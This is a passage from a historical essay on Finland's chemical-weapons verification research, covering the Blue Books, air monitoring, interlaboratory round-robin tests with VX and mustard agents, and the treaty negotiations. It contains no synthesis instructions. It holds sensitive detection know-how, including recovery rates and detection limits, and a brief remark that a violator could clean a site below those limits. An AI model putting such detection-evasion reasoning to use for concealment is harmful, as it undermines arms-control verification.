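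It therefore makes sense for a laboratory to flag possible agents readily during screening, so that it is less likely to miss one, and to demand strong evidence before confirming them, so that innocent people are not accused. But if it demands more evidence than a small, decayed sample can provide, it will start rejecting correct identifications.

The right balance between false positives and false negatives also depends on the inspection. At an ordinary chemical plant, where almost everyone expects a clean result, a false positive is the greater danger. After a suspected attack, a false negative could help the attacker deny it.

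### Enzyme tests and instruments

In 1972 Korhonen promised more from enzyme tests than from chromatography. By the end of the decade, however, the project proposed a system based on instruments and reference data. Suomi does not explain the change, but the chemistry suggests several reasons.

Enzyme tests could reveal agents missing from the reference data, but chemists could not use them to identify a compound or to tell an agent from an insecticide. The tests also became less useful as a sample aged, because nerve agents break down into products that generally do not block the enzyme. A sample that reached the laboratory weeks after an attack could test negative even though it still contained chemical evidence.

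Enzyme tests for nerve agents could not find mustard gas, which harms the body in another way. Instruments worked for both kinds of agent if the laboratory had the reference data. They also produced a spectrum that chemists in another country could examine for themselves, which matters when the result may lead to an accusation.

Instruments had clearly prevailed over enzyme tests by 2005. The handbook's chapters on laboratory analysis of environmental samples cover gas and liquid chromatography, mass spectrometry, nuclear magnetic resonance, infrared spectroscopy and capillary electrophoresis, which separates compounds with an electric field. No chapter is devoted to enzyme tests.

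The preference for instruments made a new agent harder to recognise. Without reference data, a good chemist can still use fragments and magnetic resonance signals to propose a structure, and the laboratory can then make that compound and compare it with the sample, but this takes time, skill and enough material. An enzyme test could at least warn the chemist that there was something to look for, so the two would have worked well together, with the enzyme test for screening and the instruments for identification.

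### The 1977 volume and the proposal for a standard

On 19 August 1977 Juhani Muhonen, a counsellor at Finland's mission in Geneva, sent the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament a booklet called *Chemical and Instrumental Verification of Organophosphorus Warfare Agents*. He wrote in his letter, which the conference reproduced, that ARNEK had prepared the booklet for the foreign ministry. It was the first of the publications later known as the Blue Books.

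The booklet's title claimed that chemists could verify nerve agents and related compounds by combining chemical tests with instruments. Given the 1972 plans, the chemical tests may well have included enzyme tests. ARNEK kept to the organophosphorus compounds that the project had chosen that year, so the booklet's method did not cover chemical weapons in general.

Other countries were also working on such problems. The same conference report lists a Dutch paper from 1977 on finding nerve agents, their decomposition products or their starting materials downstream of chemical plants. It also includes Soviet papers on monitoring a ban and verifying the destruction of stocks.

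According to Suomi, the Finnish project's chemists arranged their chosen techniques into a system for analysing very small amounts, then proposed it as the basis for an international standard. She cites CCD/577 of 1978 and CD/103 of 1980 for the proposal.

The wording of other Finnish publications fits her account. *Letter dated 16 July 1979 from the Ambassador (Political Affairs)* (Permanent Mission of Finland, 1979) presented work on identifying potential organophosphorus agents as "an approach for the standardization of techniques and reference data". A later volume, *Identification of degradation products of potential organophosphorus warfare agents* (1980), used that phrase as its subtitle.

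Both superpowers praised the project in Geneva, and in 1980 the foreign ministry called it Finland's most important technical contribution to the disarmament negotiations. This is good evidence that the project was succeeding as foreign policy, but weaker evidence that the proposed standard worked. Diplomats could not tell whether a laboratory in another country would get the same answer from the same sample. That required tests between laboratories, which came later.

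The reference data continued to grow. *Systematic Identification of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Permanent Mission of Finland, 1982) covered agents without phosphorus, such as mustard gas. A later report with the same main title (Permanent Mission of Finland, 1983) added precursors, degradation products of agents without phosphorus, and some potential future agents.

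## Publishing the methods in the Blue Books

The reports that Finland sent to Geneva in 1982 and 1983 belonged to a series called *Methodology and Instrumentation for Sampling and Analysis in the Verification of Chemical Disarmament*. The volumes had blue covers, so chemists called them the Blue Books. *Blue Book*, VERIFIN's page on the series, counts 22 volumes from 1977 to 1994. The foreign ministry's project must have produced nearly all of them before it became VERIFIN.

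The ministry distributed the volumes through diplomatic channels. Kurttu (1982), in *Letter dated 27 July 1982*, asked the Geneva committee to circulate the volume on agents without phosphorus as an official document. Members received a limited number of copies in English and could request more from the ministry in Helsinki. Ten years later Hynninen (1992), in *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland*, sent what he called the seventeenth volume. By then, non-member states that took part in the conference's work also received copies. Few diplomats probably read the hundreds of pages of chemical measurements, but delegations could forward the books to their governments' chemists, who could judge whether the work was sound.

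Five more volumes appeared in the two and a half years after Hynninen's letter, if he and VERIFIN counted them in the same way. During that time states signed the treaty and began to set up its inspectorate, so the project was publishing fastest when others were about to need the methods.

### What the parts were for

The series had eight lettered parts, whose titles give a fair idea of their uses.

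| Part | Subject | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A | General reports | A negotiator could learn which questions chemists were able to answer |
| B | Systematic identification of agents | A chemist could compare an unknown compound with measurements of known ones |
| C | Trace analysis | A chemist could choose a way to find very small amounts of an agent |
| D | Standard operating procedures | Two laboratories could carry out the same steps, and a negotiator could see what inspectors would have to do |
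| E | Computer-aided techniques | A laboratory could use computers to handle and search its data |
| F | International interlaboratory comparisons | A negotiator could see whether laboratories in different countries agreed |
| G | Training programme | A government could plan what to teach its chemists, and on which instruments |
| H | Comparisons run by the treaty's provisional secretariat | The future inspectorate could see how ready the laboratories were |

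The 119-page *Technical evaluation of selected scientific methods for the verification of chemical disarmament* (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, 1984) was perhaps the most convenient volume for negotiators.

Part B grew beyond the nerve agents and mustard gas of the early volumes. A 1986 volume covered mycotoxins, poisons produced by moulds. These were a sensitive subject because in 1981 the United States had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using them in South-East Asia, and scientists were still arguing about the evidence. Working chemists wrote the series. Mesilaakso, for example, joined a research group in 1985 that analysed toxins by nuclear magnetic resonance, and began co-writing Blue Books at about that time.

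### Looking for traces in the air outside

The early reference data helped chemists who already had a sample. In the mid-1980s the project also worked on air monitoring. A chemical plant loses a little of what it makes through vents, leaks and waste, and chemists who could detect those traces downwind might learn something about the plant without entering it. This would be useful because inspectors' access to industry was still in dispute in the negotiations.

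The research filled three volumes, about 730 pages in all. The first, from 1985, dealt with developing and evaluating the basic techniques. The second, the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Air monitoring as a means for verification of chemical disarmament* (1986), reported field tests. The third, from 1987, covered further development and more testing, which suggests that the first field tests left problems to solve. Finland's national library catalogues all three volumes under part B, but chemists cited the first and third as C.2 and C.4, which places them in trace analysis.

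To monitor air, chemists usually pump a measured volume of it through a tube packed with a material that traps organic vapours. In the laboratory, they release the vapours with heat or a solvent and identify them much as they would identify chemicals in a soil extract. Dividing the amount found by the volume of air gives the concentration.

The main obstacle is dilution. For a steady release at ground level over flat land, a standard formula gives the average concentration in the middle of the plume:

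C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

Here *Q* is the amount released per second and *u* is the wind speed. The terms *σy* and *σz* measure how far the plume has spread sideways and upwards, and both grow with distance.

In a hypothetical example, a plant leaks one gram of an agent an hour, or about 280 micrograms a second, into a wind of three metres a second. In overcast weather over open country, the plume one kilometre away would have typical spreads of about 76 metres sideways and 38 metres upwards. The formula gives a concentration of about 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per cubic metre of air. At ten kilometres, the spreads would be about 566 and 150 metres, and the concentration would be about 0.35 nanograms per cubic metre, roughly 30 times lower.

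Suppose also that the instrument needs one nanogram to identify the agent. A pump that draws one cubic metre an hour would collect enough in six minutes at the nearer point, if the tube trapped all the agent. At the farther point it would need nearly three hours, and the wind would have to blow from the same direction throughout. A pump 20 times as powerful would shorten this to under nine minutes. However, it would also collect 20 times as much exhaust fume, solvent and pesticide per minute, and the chemist would have to find the agent among them. Chemists therefore had to collect more air and also make the analysis more selective.

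Air monitoring could give someone a reason to ask for an inspection, but even a very sensitive method could not show that a site was clean. Finding a nerve agent downwind of a factory would be serious, although the chemist would also need samples from upwind to show that it came from the factory. Finding nothing would prove little, because the plant might be well sealed or idle that week, and a stockpile in intact containers may release nothing.

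Readers of the volumes seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Two Soviet authors cited the air-monitoring work repeatedly in a Pugwash book published in 1990, but they still wanted systematic on-site inspections, in which inspectors would seal closed plants and return to check the seals. The sampling methods were also useful on site, where chemicals in the air are less diluted. The OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents* lists air, soil, water and decontamination solutions among the materials VERIFIN has studied intensively, and mentions its published procedures for on-site analysis.

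### From research reports to a manual

A research report describes how well a technique performed. An inspector's laboratory also needs a recommended operating procedure, which gives tested, written instructions for one step of sampling or analysis. The procedure must specify the solvent, amounts and times so that a chemist can do the same work without consulting its authors.

A recent example shows the form, although it belongs to another project and concerns explosives. *Chemical analysis of sea-dumped explosives in sediment* (Hakulinen, Kuula and colleagues) begins by stating which substances and which material the procedure covers. It summarises the method, then describes how to prepare the sample, run the instrument and evaluate the result. The document has a version number, so a laboratory can state exactly which instructions it followed.

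The Finnish project began moving in this direction in 1988 with a volume of standard operating procedures. Laboratories in other countries then tested procedures on samples in the interlaboratory comparisons. In 1994 Marjatta Rautio edited the last volume of the original series, a collection whose title described the procedures as "recommended". The word was accurate because Finland had no authority to set standards for other countries' laboratories.

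The next edition did not appear until 2011, by which time laboratory practice had changed. One example is liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, which separates compounds in a liquid and so suits those that do not vaporise easily. Zuas, a chemist at the Indonesian Institute of Sciences, recalls that few laboratories had used it for chemicals relevant to the treaty, partly because it was expensive and looked difficult. It then became cheaper, sturdier and easier to operate. A manual from 1994 could still be correct but omit the technique a chemist would now try first.

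The authorship also changed. The 2011 edition had more than 48 authors and reviewers from 14 laboratories in 12 countries, according to a speech by the OPCW's Director-General at the workshop that launched the book (Üzümcü, 2011, *Third International Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*). The 2017 edition involved more than 70 people and 22 laboratories, according to Finland's statement to the OPCW's members (OPCW, 2018). VERIFIN coordinated both editions.

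*The New Blue Book*, VERIFIN's announcement of the 2017 edition, lists new chapters on sediment, biomedical samples, toxic chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and a group of poisons that includes ricin. Ricin, a protein from castor beans, is far too large to pass through a gas chromatograph, so the edition added methods that the early volumes had not needed for nerve agents, such as immunocapture, which uses antibodies to pull a toxin out of a sample. The edition also gave more space to validation, which means showing that a method works as claimed.

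The 2023 edition, which Paula Vanninen edited, has 1,293 pages. VERIFIN offers it as a single electronic file and sells a printed version in four parts for 300 euros. The listed contributors are 29 institutes in 19 countries and the OPCW's own laboratory. They include military laboratories from China, India and the United States and public health bodies such as Germany's Robert Koch Institute, but no Russian institute. The Finns had started by presenting their own results to other governments, and by 2023 they were editing a manual that many of those governments' chemists had helped write.

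The chair of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board writes in the foreword that the procedures are meant to serve as guidelines for designated laboratories, as training material and as a basis for accreditation. In accreditation, an outside body examines a laboratory and confirms that it is competent to carry out particular tests. VERIFIN could build its own accredited methods on procedures it had already published and discussed with other laboratories. Chemists who use a published procedure still have the main task of showing that it works with their own instruments.

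### Who used the books

The best evidence that the methods were used in a laboratory comes from Zuas, who tested a procedure from the 1994 collection. Zuas tried to recover the nerve agent VX from soil, which is difficult because part of the molecule sticks to soil particles. Zuas mixed VX at five parts per million into fine sand soil from a Finnish experimental farm, waited an hour, then extracted it with six different solvents, using three samples for each.

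The Blue Book's solvent, methanol with one per cent triethylamine, recovered 51 per cent of the VX. Methanol with ammonium hydroxide recovered 60 per cent, and cold, acidified water 58 per cent. Neutral water recovered only about 30 per cent. Acid helps because it gives the VX molecule an electric charge, making it more soluble in water. With three samples per solvent and some scatter between them, the two higher recoveries are not clearly better than the Blue Book's, but they are at least as good, and cold, acidified water is a simpler solvent.

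Zuas also stored some of the soil at room temperature and extracted it with the cold, acidified water. Recovery fell to 19 per cent after two weeks and 12 per cent after four. Delay therefore reduced recovery far more than a poor choice of solvent would have, so a laboratory could follow the manual perfectly and still find little if the soil had been stored for weeks.

Because the method had been published, Zuas could replace one ingredient, keep the rest and report the difference as a number. But VERIFIN supplied the VX, the other chemicals and the equipment, so the test was not fully independent.

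The two Soviet authors in the 1990 Pugwash book cited at least five Finnish volumes: the technical evaluation of 1984, two on air monitoring, the one on mycotoxins and the operating procedures of 1988. They often gave page numbers, which suggests that they had read the books closely and were not citing them just to be polite. They also cited Swedish, Dutch and American research, so the Finnish volumes had become part of a technical literature that both blocs read. The citations do not show that any Soviet laboratory followed the Finnish procedures. In the scientific literature, other chemists cited volumes from the series, including the 1987 air-monitoring volume and the first interlaboratory report.

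The name has also entered the inspectorate's vocabulary. The OPCW's *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026), written by a temporary working group of experts, lists "Blue Book" as an abbreviation for the recommended operating procedures. The abbreviation doesn't show how closely laboratories follow them.

Some of the praise is harder to weigh. Üzümcü called the Blue Books the "foremost reference point" for the basic procedures of many laboratories. He was well placed to know, but he was VERIFIN's guest at a launch and did not say which laboratories he meant. *Brief in English*, in the Helsinki student newspaper Ylioppilaslehti, reports that people in Israel call VERIFIN's publications "Blue Bibles". The nickname appears in an article about VERIFIN's director, and it is evidence of the books' reputation abroad, but not of whether anyone in Israel worked from them.

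### The case for publishing, and a worry about it

Finland's decision in 1971 to share its knowledge without restriction gave laboratories a practical way to investigate disagreements about a sample. When each laboratory uses its own secret method, nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from the chemistry or from politics. Laboratories that follow the same published procedure can go through it step by step and look for where their results diverge. This mattered a good deal between two military blocs that each expected the other to cheat.

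Violators can read the books too. The usual reply to this concern is that identifying an agent takes different knowledge from producing one. A mass spectrum or retention index helps a chemist recognise sarin, but it does not explain how to make it in quantity, keep it stable or load it into a shell. This reply is convincing as long as the books contain no instructions for making the agents.

The case for publishing is less convincing when it comes to evasion. The books show which agents are missing from the reference data, and a state that knows the smallest amount a method can detect could clean a site to below that level. Secrecy would make such planning harder, but it would also leave honest states with no means of checking an accusation. Even with the published methods, a violator would have to guess correctly about every trace the plant had left in soil, water and waste.

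## Testing whether different laboratories reach the same answer

Published methods let chemists in different countries follow the same steps, but nobody knew whether they would find the same substance. The Finnish project coordinated four international tests of this between 1989 and 1993. In each, several laboratories analysed equivalent samples and compared their results. Chemists call this an interlaboratory comparison or round-robin test. Finland published the results in part F of the Blue Books. In 1994 the staff setting up the OPCW ran their own test.

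### Why one laboratory is not enough

If a state accuses another of keeping nerve agents and relies on its own laboratory's results, the accused state can reply that the chemists made a mistake or that their government told them what to find. Outsiders can seldom rule out either. Both replies are much weaker if laboratories in rival states find the same chemical in equivalent samples, because the accused state must then explain why chemists in friendly states got the same result as those in hostile ones.

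A second laboratory also protects against honest errors. Suppose two laboratories each wrongly report an agent in one clean sample in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same clean sample only once in 10,000. But requiring two positive results also means missing more violations. If each laboratory independently detects an agent in 90 per cent of the samples that contain one, both will detect it in only 81 per cent. The rule therefore needs laboratories that rarely miss an agent.

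The calculation fails if both laboratories make the same mistake for the same reason, such as using the same faulty reference spectrum. A test can reveal this kind of error because the organisers know what they put in the samples and can compare the laboratories' answers with that as well as with each other.

Even a government that accepts this reasoning may not want foreigners to analyse its samples. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes American legislation that prohibits the OPCW from sending samples outside the United States for analysis, to protect national security. Under such a rule, a rival would have to trust a clean result from an American laboratory or from the inspectors' portable instruments.

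### Soil, then a simulated pesticide plant

The 1989 test used soil. A Canadian report, Defence Research Establishment Suffield's *Analysis of soil samples for chemical warfare agents*, almost certainly describes it. Finland sent out four samples, and the Canadians confirmed the nerve agent VX and two related compounds in three of them, at 2 to 40 parts per million.

*Preparation and analysis of samples for the third Round Robin verification exercise* (Wils, 1992) reports that the organisers had added 10 to 100 parts per million. Canada's lower figures are consistent with the losses Zuas measured for VX in soil.

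In November 1990 the project sent samples to national laboratories in 15 countries, among them the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The samples supposedly came from an inspection of a pesticide plant. Canada received 29 of them, including cotton swabs, water, charcoal and other absorbent materials.

D'Agostino, Hancock and colleagues (1991) explain in *Canadian Contribution to the 1990 United Nations Round Robin Analytical Verification Exercise* that the Canadian chemists had expected soil and water from a suspected attack. They found the instructions insufficient, so they drafted their own objectives, which Finland agreed to in principle. The chemists would identify the main components of each sample and look for scheduled chemicals that made up about 1 per cent or more of the organic material. They allowed about a week for the analysis and left the inspectorate to judge whether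 the plant had broken the treaty.

Four analysts spent 170 working hours on the chromatography. The team identified more than 20 compounds and correctly concluded that the plant made the insecticide dichlorvos. One swab held 20 milligrams of trimethyl phosphite, 11 of dimethyl phosphite and 0.4 of dimethyl methylphosphonate, which was on the draft treaty's schedules. This scheduled chemical made up about 1.2 per cent of what the team measured in that swab, barely passing their threshold.

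They also found dioctyl methylphosphonates, a group of scheduled chemicals that nobody had reported before. Unlike dichlorvos, these chemicals contain the direct bond between phosphorus and carbon that Korhonen had in 1972 called characteristic of nerve agents.

Dutch and Swiss chemists identified a previously unknown potential warfare agent from the same chemical family as sarin (Wils, Hulst and colleagues, 1992, *Identification of an octyl methylphosphonofluoridate mixture in chemical industry samples*). They combined two forms of mass spectrometry with nuclear magnetic resonance.

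Canada's summary table does not include this agent, which may have fallen below the Canadian threshold or broken down before the analysis. An inspectorate with only the Canadian report would have had reason for suspicion but would not have known that the plant held an agent. The laboratories had no common rule on how thoroughly to search, and that alone could produce different answers from the same material.

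### A simulated military base

The 1991 test is the best documented. In the letter sent to Geneva with the results in June 1992, Hynninen wrote that laboratories from 15 countries had taken part and called the volume a joint contribution by all of them. At Spiez in Switzerland in March 1991, experts had discussed the pesticide-plant test, and a Dutch defence laboratory, TNO Prins Maurits, had volunteered to make the next samples.

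The Dutch sent samples to 16 laboratories in 14 other countries. The recipients included a US Army centre, China's Institute of Chemical Defence and two Soviet laboratories, one under the chemical industry ministry and the other under the Academy of Sciences. An Indian laboratory also received samples, but a later Canadian list of participants omits India, so the laboratory may not have reported a result.

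Wils explains that the Dutch chemists chose dirty, ordinary materials for the samples because recent trial inspections at air bases in the Netherlands and Germany had produced material with a lot of oil and solvent in it. They used black rubber window seals from a car dump, metal plates with the Dutch army's green paint, and concrete from the construction of a new laboratory.

The earlier tests had used nerve agents, so this one used mustard gas and related chemicals, which contain no phosphorus. A laboratory that looked only for phosphorus would have found none of them. Each material contained two chemicals that the laboratories had to find, six in all, plus diesel fuel from a petrol station. The concrete contained about 40 times as much diesel as either of its two chemicals.

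Each laboratory received nine samples. For each material, two samples contained the added chemicals and one was a blank. The Dutch numbered the bottles but did not mark the blanks, to see which laboratories would report a chemical that was not there.

They packed the bottles in wooden boxes, after dropping a test box one metre onto a concrete floor. The Finnish embassy in The Hague labelled the boxes, which then travelled by diplomatic mail to Dutch embassies. All the laboratories were to start on 21 October. This left time for the boxes to reach distant countries, but the chemicals could decay in the meantime.

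The Dutch chemists therefore kept control samples and measured them during the test. After 19 days, they recovered 69 per cent of the mustard gas from the rubber and 53 per cent of a related chemical from the paint. Enough of both remained to detect, so decay alone would not explain why a laboratory missed them. However, the controls were kept in a cold room, while the boxes may have become warm on the journey.

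In Canada, five analysts completed the chromatography in seven working days, for a total of 175 working hours. Two people then spent another 50 hours on the report, which they finished on 4 November.

### How the laboratories did

*Canadian Contribution to the 1991 United Nations Round Robin Analytical Verification Exercise* (D'Agostino, Hancock and colleagues, 1993) reports that only five laboratories identified all the added chemicals. Some also reported false positives. The paper does not say how many, or which laboratories reported them.

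The list of participants has 16 laboratories, including the Dutch one that made the samples. Five out of 16 is 31 per cent. If an inspectorate had picked two of the 16 at random, the chance that both were among the five would have been one in 12 (5/16 × 4/15).

This measure is harsh, since a laboratory that found mustard gas in the rubber but missed a degradation product in the concrete would still have exposed the violation. But a state disputing the finding could point to every difference between the two reports.

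The Canadians do not explain what went wrong elsewhere, but the Dutch experiments suggest several likely causes, including poor extraction. The Dutch recovered over 90 per cent of the chemicals from the rubber when they treated it with solvent and ultrasound for 30 minutes, but could recover less than 30 per cent when they treated it for five. Canada used a different solvent for five minutes, and a second extraction of one piece yielded about 80 per cent as much as the first. The Canadians still identified both chemicals because their instruments needed only a small part of what was there.

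The rubber caused another problem because it contained about 30 per cent heavy hydrocarbons, which blurred the signals from the gas chromatograph and made the instrument less sensitive. The Dutch avoided this by gently heating a small piece of rubber, which released the mustard gas and left most of the hydrocarbons behind.

Thiodiglycol sulphone, a degradation product of mustard gas in the concrete, was probably among the easiest chemicals to miss. The Canadian team could not see it above the background with standard mass spectrometry. They found it when they used a gentler way of charging the molecules, and again after derivatisation. They had no reference sample, so they made some.

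Some of the false positives may have been correct identifications. D'Agostino and colleagues use the term for any compound that the organisers had not deliberately added. The Dutch found triethanolamine in their own concrete. It is a common cement additive and also a precursor of a nitrogen mustard, a chemical related to mustard gas. By that definition, a laboratory that reported it would have reported a false positive, even though the chemical was there. In a real inspection the report would be correct, and the inspectors would need to know enough about cement to explain it.

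### One laboratory's results, worked through

Wils published the code numbers of the blanks, so a reader can mark Canada's answers.

| Material | Chemicals added | Canada found both in | Blank | Canada's result for the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber | Mustard gas and mustard disulphide | R46 and R47 | R48 | Nothing relevant |
| Painted metal | Sesquimustard and dimustard ether | P46 and P48 | P47 | Nothing relevant |
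| Concrete | Thiodiglycol and its sulphone | C47 and C48 | C46 | Nothing relevant |

The detection rate is the share of added chemicals that a laboratory found. Canada had six samples with two added chemicals in each and found all 12, a rate of 100 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of blanks in which the laboratory reported a relevant chemical. For Canada this was 0 out of 3. Canada also reported an impurity of sesquimustard on the painted plates, which is excluded from this calculation because it was actually present, having come with the Dutch stock.

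If the samples had come from a base whose owner denied having mustard gas, the detection rate would estimate how likely the laboratory was to expose a false denial, and the false-positive rate how likely it was to contradict a true one. Canada's result is as good as the test allowed, but nine samples are too few to establish either rate. A laboratory that wrongly reported agents in six out of ten clean samples would still report all three clean samples correctly about 6 per cent of the time. One that fully solved only seven out of ten contaminated samples would fully solve all six about 12 per cent of the time.

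Pooling the results from all the laboratories would give a firmer estimate of the false-positive rate. The Dutch sent out 48 blank samples. A single false report among them would put the rate at about 2 per cent, which is too high for an inspectorate that expects nearly all its samples to be clean.

### From comparing laboratories to testing instructions

The purpose of the tests changed as the treaty came closer. The volumes on the 1989 and 1990 tests had "testing of existing procedures" in their titles, and each laboratory largely used the methods it already had. Such a test can show that two laboratories disagree, but not whether the method or the chemist caused the difference. The 1993 volume was about validating procedures for water and soil. VERIFIN has not yet put this volume online, nor those on the 1991 and 1994 tests.

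The 1994 test was run by the provisional technical secretariat, the staff of the commission that prepared for the OPCW. *Results of the first provisional technical secretariat interlaboratory comparison test* (1995) describes a US Army laboratory's part in it. The laboratory's main task was to try out the extraction and preparation steps in the recommended operating procedures, the collection Rautio edited in 1994, alongside its own methods. The Army chemists took four weeks, from starting sample preparation on 16 May to finishing the analysis on 12 June.

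Reporting and identification also became more uniform, although the evidence comes mainly from Canada. In both 1990 and 1991 the Canadians recorded their instrument settings in tables that had a line for the country's name, which suggests that the laboratories shared a form. In 1990 they could usually confirm the main components of a sample against known compounds. In 1991 they did so for every relevant chemical they reported, and listed the techniques that supported each identification.

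A new mass spectrometer also reduced the smallest amount they could detect in a full scan from 1–5 nanograms to 0.1–0.5 nanograms.

Detailed rules for marking the answers took longer to develop. In September 1997, the OPCW first presented laboratories with more precise criteria for its own graded tests (OPCW, 1998). The Dutch laboratory and VERIFIN helped the secretariat with the criteria.

### What the tests could not show

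The Dutch kept decay in the 1991 samples small and aimed for concentrations of tens of parts per million, so their test did not cover faint traces that had lain outdoors for weeks. It also did not cover sample collection. Inspectors at a contested site might search the wrong building or arrive after the host had replaced the soil.

Nearly four years after the treaty entered into force, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2001), an American weapons laboratory, reported that no laboratory had yet analysed a genuine inspection sample. The laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* explains that genuine samples would arrive in three unmarked containers, one of them holding a blank, whereas the OPCW's graded tests identified the blank. In this respect, the 1991 test was closer to a real inspection than the OPCW's tests were.

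The tests also measured skill in exercises, when no government was accused of a violation. A state laboratory that scored well might still report dishonestly if its own country could be found guilty.

The laboratories only had to identify what was in a sample. Finding out where an agent came from is a separate problem, which VERIFIN's chemists are still working on with colleagues abroad. Säde, Delaporte and colleagues (2023) propose a common sample that laboratories can use to check their work in chemical forensics (*Interlaboratory development and proposition for a new quality control sample*).

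Finally, the laboratories were volunteers. The 1991 test had none from the Middle East, Africa or Latin America, although Iraq had used chemical weapons extensively in the 1980s. A government that expected its laboratory to do badly, or that intended to cheat, could decline to take part. The average laboratory worldwide was therefore probably worse than the results suggest, and even among the volunteers, about two-thirds missed something.

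## What the Finnish work changed in the treaty

Hynninen sent the results of the 1991 test to Geneva in June 1992. Only five laboratories had found all the added chemicals, yet the negotiators reached final agreement on the treaty three months later. Governments evidently did not insist that laboratories get matching results before accepting a ban.

Even so, the Finnish chemists have received much credit. In the doctoral thesis *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) writes that their discoveries pointed to a system with "a very high probability of violation detection". Their work might have helped governments agree on a treaty, influenced what the treaty says about samples, or shaped the laboratory system that the OPCW later set up. The evidence that it shaped the laboratory system is much better than the evidence that it helped bring about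 a treaty.

### A seat at the Geneva meetings

The Geneva disarmament conference admitted Finland to the discussions on chemical weapons on 25 April 1979, the clearest sign of the country's standing. The date comes from the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Thirty-First Meeting* (1979), but Suomi places the decision in the summer.

The conference had just changed its name and its rules. A special session of the United Nations General Assembly had asked it to let interested non-members submit papers and help discuss them. According to the annual report of the Committee on Disarmament (1979), 26 non-members announced that they would attend its plenary meetings that year, and five asked to take part in the work. Finland's invitation covered both formal and informal meetings on chemical weapons. The informal meetings mattered because the committee held almost as many of them in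 1979 (50) as formal ones (52).

No other outsider had such access to the chemical weapons talks that spring. Switzerland and Spain could only make a statement on the subject. Denmark gained similar access on 17 July, according to a later meeting record of the Committee on Disarmament (1979). Its invitation was slightly wider than Finland's, since it also covered any working group the committee might set up on chemical weapons. Suomi is therefore right that Finland was first, but Denmark followed less than three months later.

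Finland's chemistry research probably helped earn it the seat, but the record does not prove this, because the committee cited only its rules of procedure when it recorded the invitation. Finland had reported its research to Geneva every year since 1973, and it continued to do so once it had the seat. On 16 July, the day the committee was due to return to chemical weapons, the Permanent Mission of Finland submitted its paper on standard techniques and reference data.

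The seat also gave Finland limited power. The committee worked by consensus among its members, so Finland, as a non-member, could not block a decision. Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating with each other in private. The day after Finland's admission, the Egyptian delegate El-Shafei complained that their brief reports had left delegates "almost totally in the dark". By 1991 the seat no longer set Finland apart. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) listed 37 non-members taking part in its work on chemical weapons.

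### Why governments agreed

The main dispute was over access. The draft treaty that Vice-President George Bush presented for the United States in 1984 would have let inspectors visit any government facility at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Moss explains that the Soviet Union and its allies objected because the wording left out private companies, which owned a large part of the American chemical industry, but covered nearly every plant in the socialist countries. A more sensitive mass spectrometer could not settle which plants had to admit inspectors.

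The Soviet position then changed for reasons unrelated to the Finnish work. The war in Afghanistan was becoming a burden, and the April 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, against officials who defended secrecy. American plans for new binary weapons, which Congress funded in 1985, probably added pressure. In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. That year, delegates from about 50 states visited the Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany, although critics complained that the display left out some known weapons. The two Soviet authors who cited the Blue Books so often did so in a 1990 book, after these events.

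In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Wyoming, agreeing to exchange data on their chemical weapons stocks and inspect each other's sites, with up to five challenge inspections each. In June 1990 they agreed to stop production and to begin destroying their stocks by the end of 1992. Moss thinks the Wyoming memorandum was probably the key step in the whole negotiation, because no treaty could work in practice without the two states that admitted to having chemical weapons.

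War in the Gulf also changed governments' calculations. In the 1980s Iraq's gas attacks caused an estimated 27,000 Iranian casualties, and the United Nations had no standing body of inspectors to send. In 1991 Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. Moss supposes that this persuaded Bush, by then president, that such weapons had little value as a deterrent. That May, Bush promised that once a treaty was in force the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation, and he asked the negotiators to finish within a year. His government also dropped its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere", reportedly because inspectors might learn what American stealth aircraft were made of.

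About a fifth of the 220-page draft was still in dispute in 1991. In March 1992 Australia submitted a complete text that kept the agreed language and proposed compromises for the rest. The committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, negotiated with many delegations and produced an updated draft. He then got a rule adopted that required unanimous approval for further changes, which made it hard for a delegation to reopen a clause it disliked.

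Each of these steps can be explained without the Finnish work. Moss concludes that political change in the Soviet Union was the critical influence.

The chemistry could plausibly have helped at one point, by making governments less worried about limits on inspectors' access. Once Washington accepted that a state might shield some secrets from inspectors, samples had to supply more of the evidence. Moss argues that residues in soil, air and waste water could reveal a violation even if inspectors could not enter every part of a plant. But in his account of the Finnish work he quotes no negotiator who reasoned this way. Suomi's statement that both superpowers praised the project relies on a book that Finland's foreign ministry published. Even if the praise was sincere, it does not show that either government changed its position.

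Moss also thinks events in Iraq vindicated the Finnish approach. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors known as UNSCOM examined Iraqi records and analysed air, soil and water. They found about ten times as many weapons as Iraq had first declared. This was more persuasive than any exercise because Iraq was trying to deceive them. However, Iraq had just lost a war and had to admit the inspectors, who could also call on an American U-2 spy plane. Their success showed what samples could add when inspectors had extraordinary powers, which no government in Geneva was offering to accept.

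### A technical study that led to no inspections

The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, still has no verification regime. In 1991 its members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical viewpoint. The experts assessed 21 measures, including sampling, and reported in 1993 that some could be useful, especially in combination. Governments then began negotiating a verification protocol. In *A Window of Opportunity for the BWC Ad Hoc Group*, Tóth (1997), who was chairing the talks, called a verification regime for the treaty a "missing link". The talks continued until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol.

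So governments do not adopt a verification system just because experts have described one. American officials argued in 2001 that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. The chemical negotiators had faced the same conflict between giving inspectors access and protecting secrets, but by 1992 both superpowers were willing to compromise.

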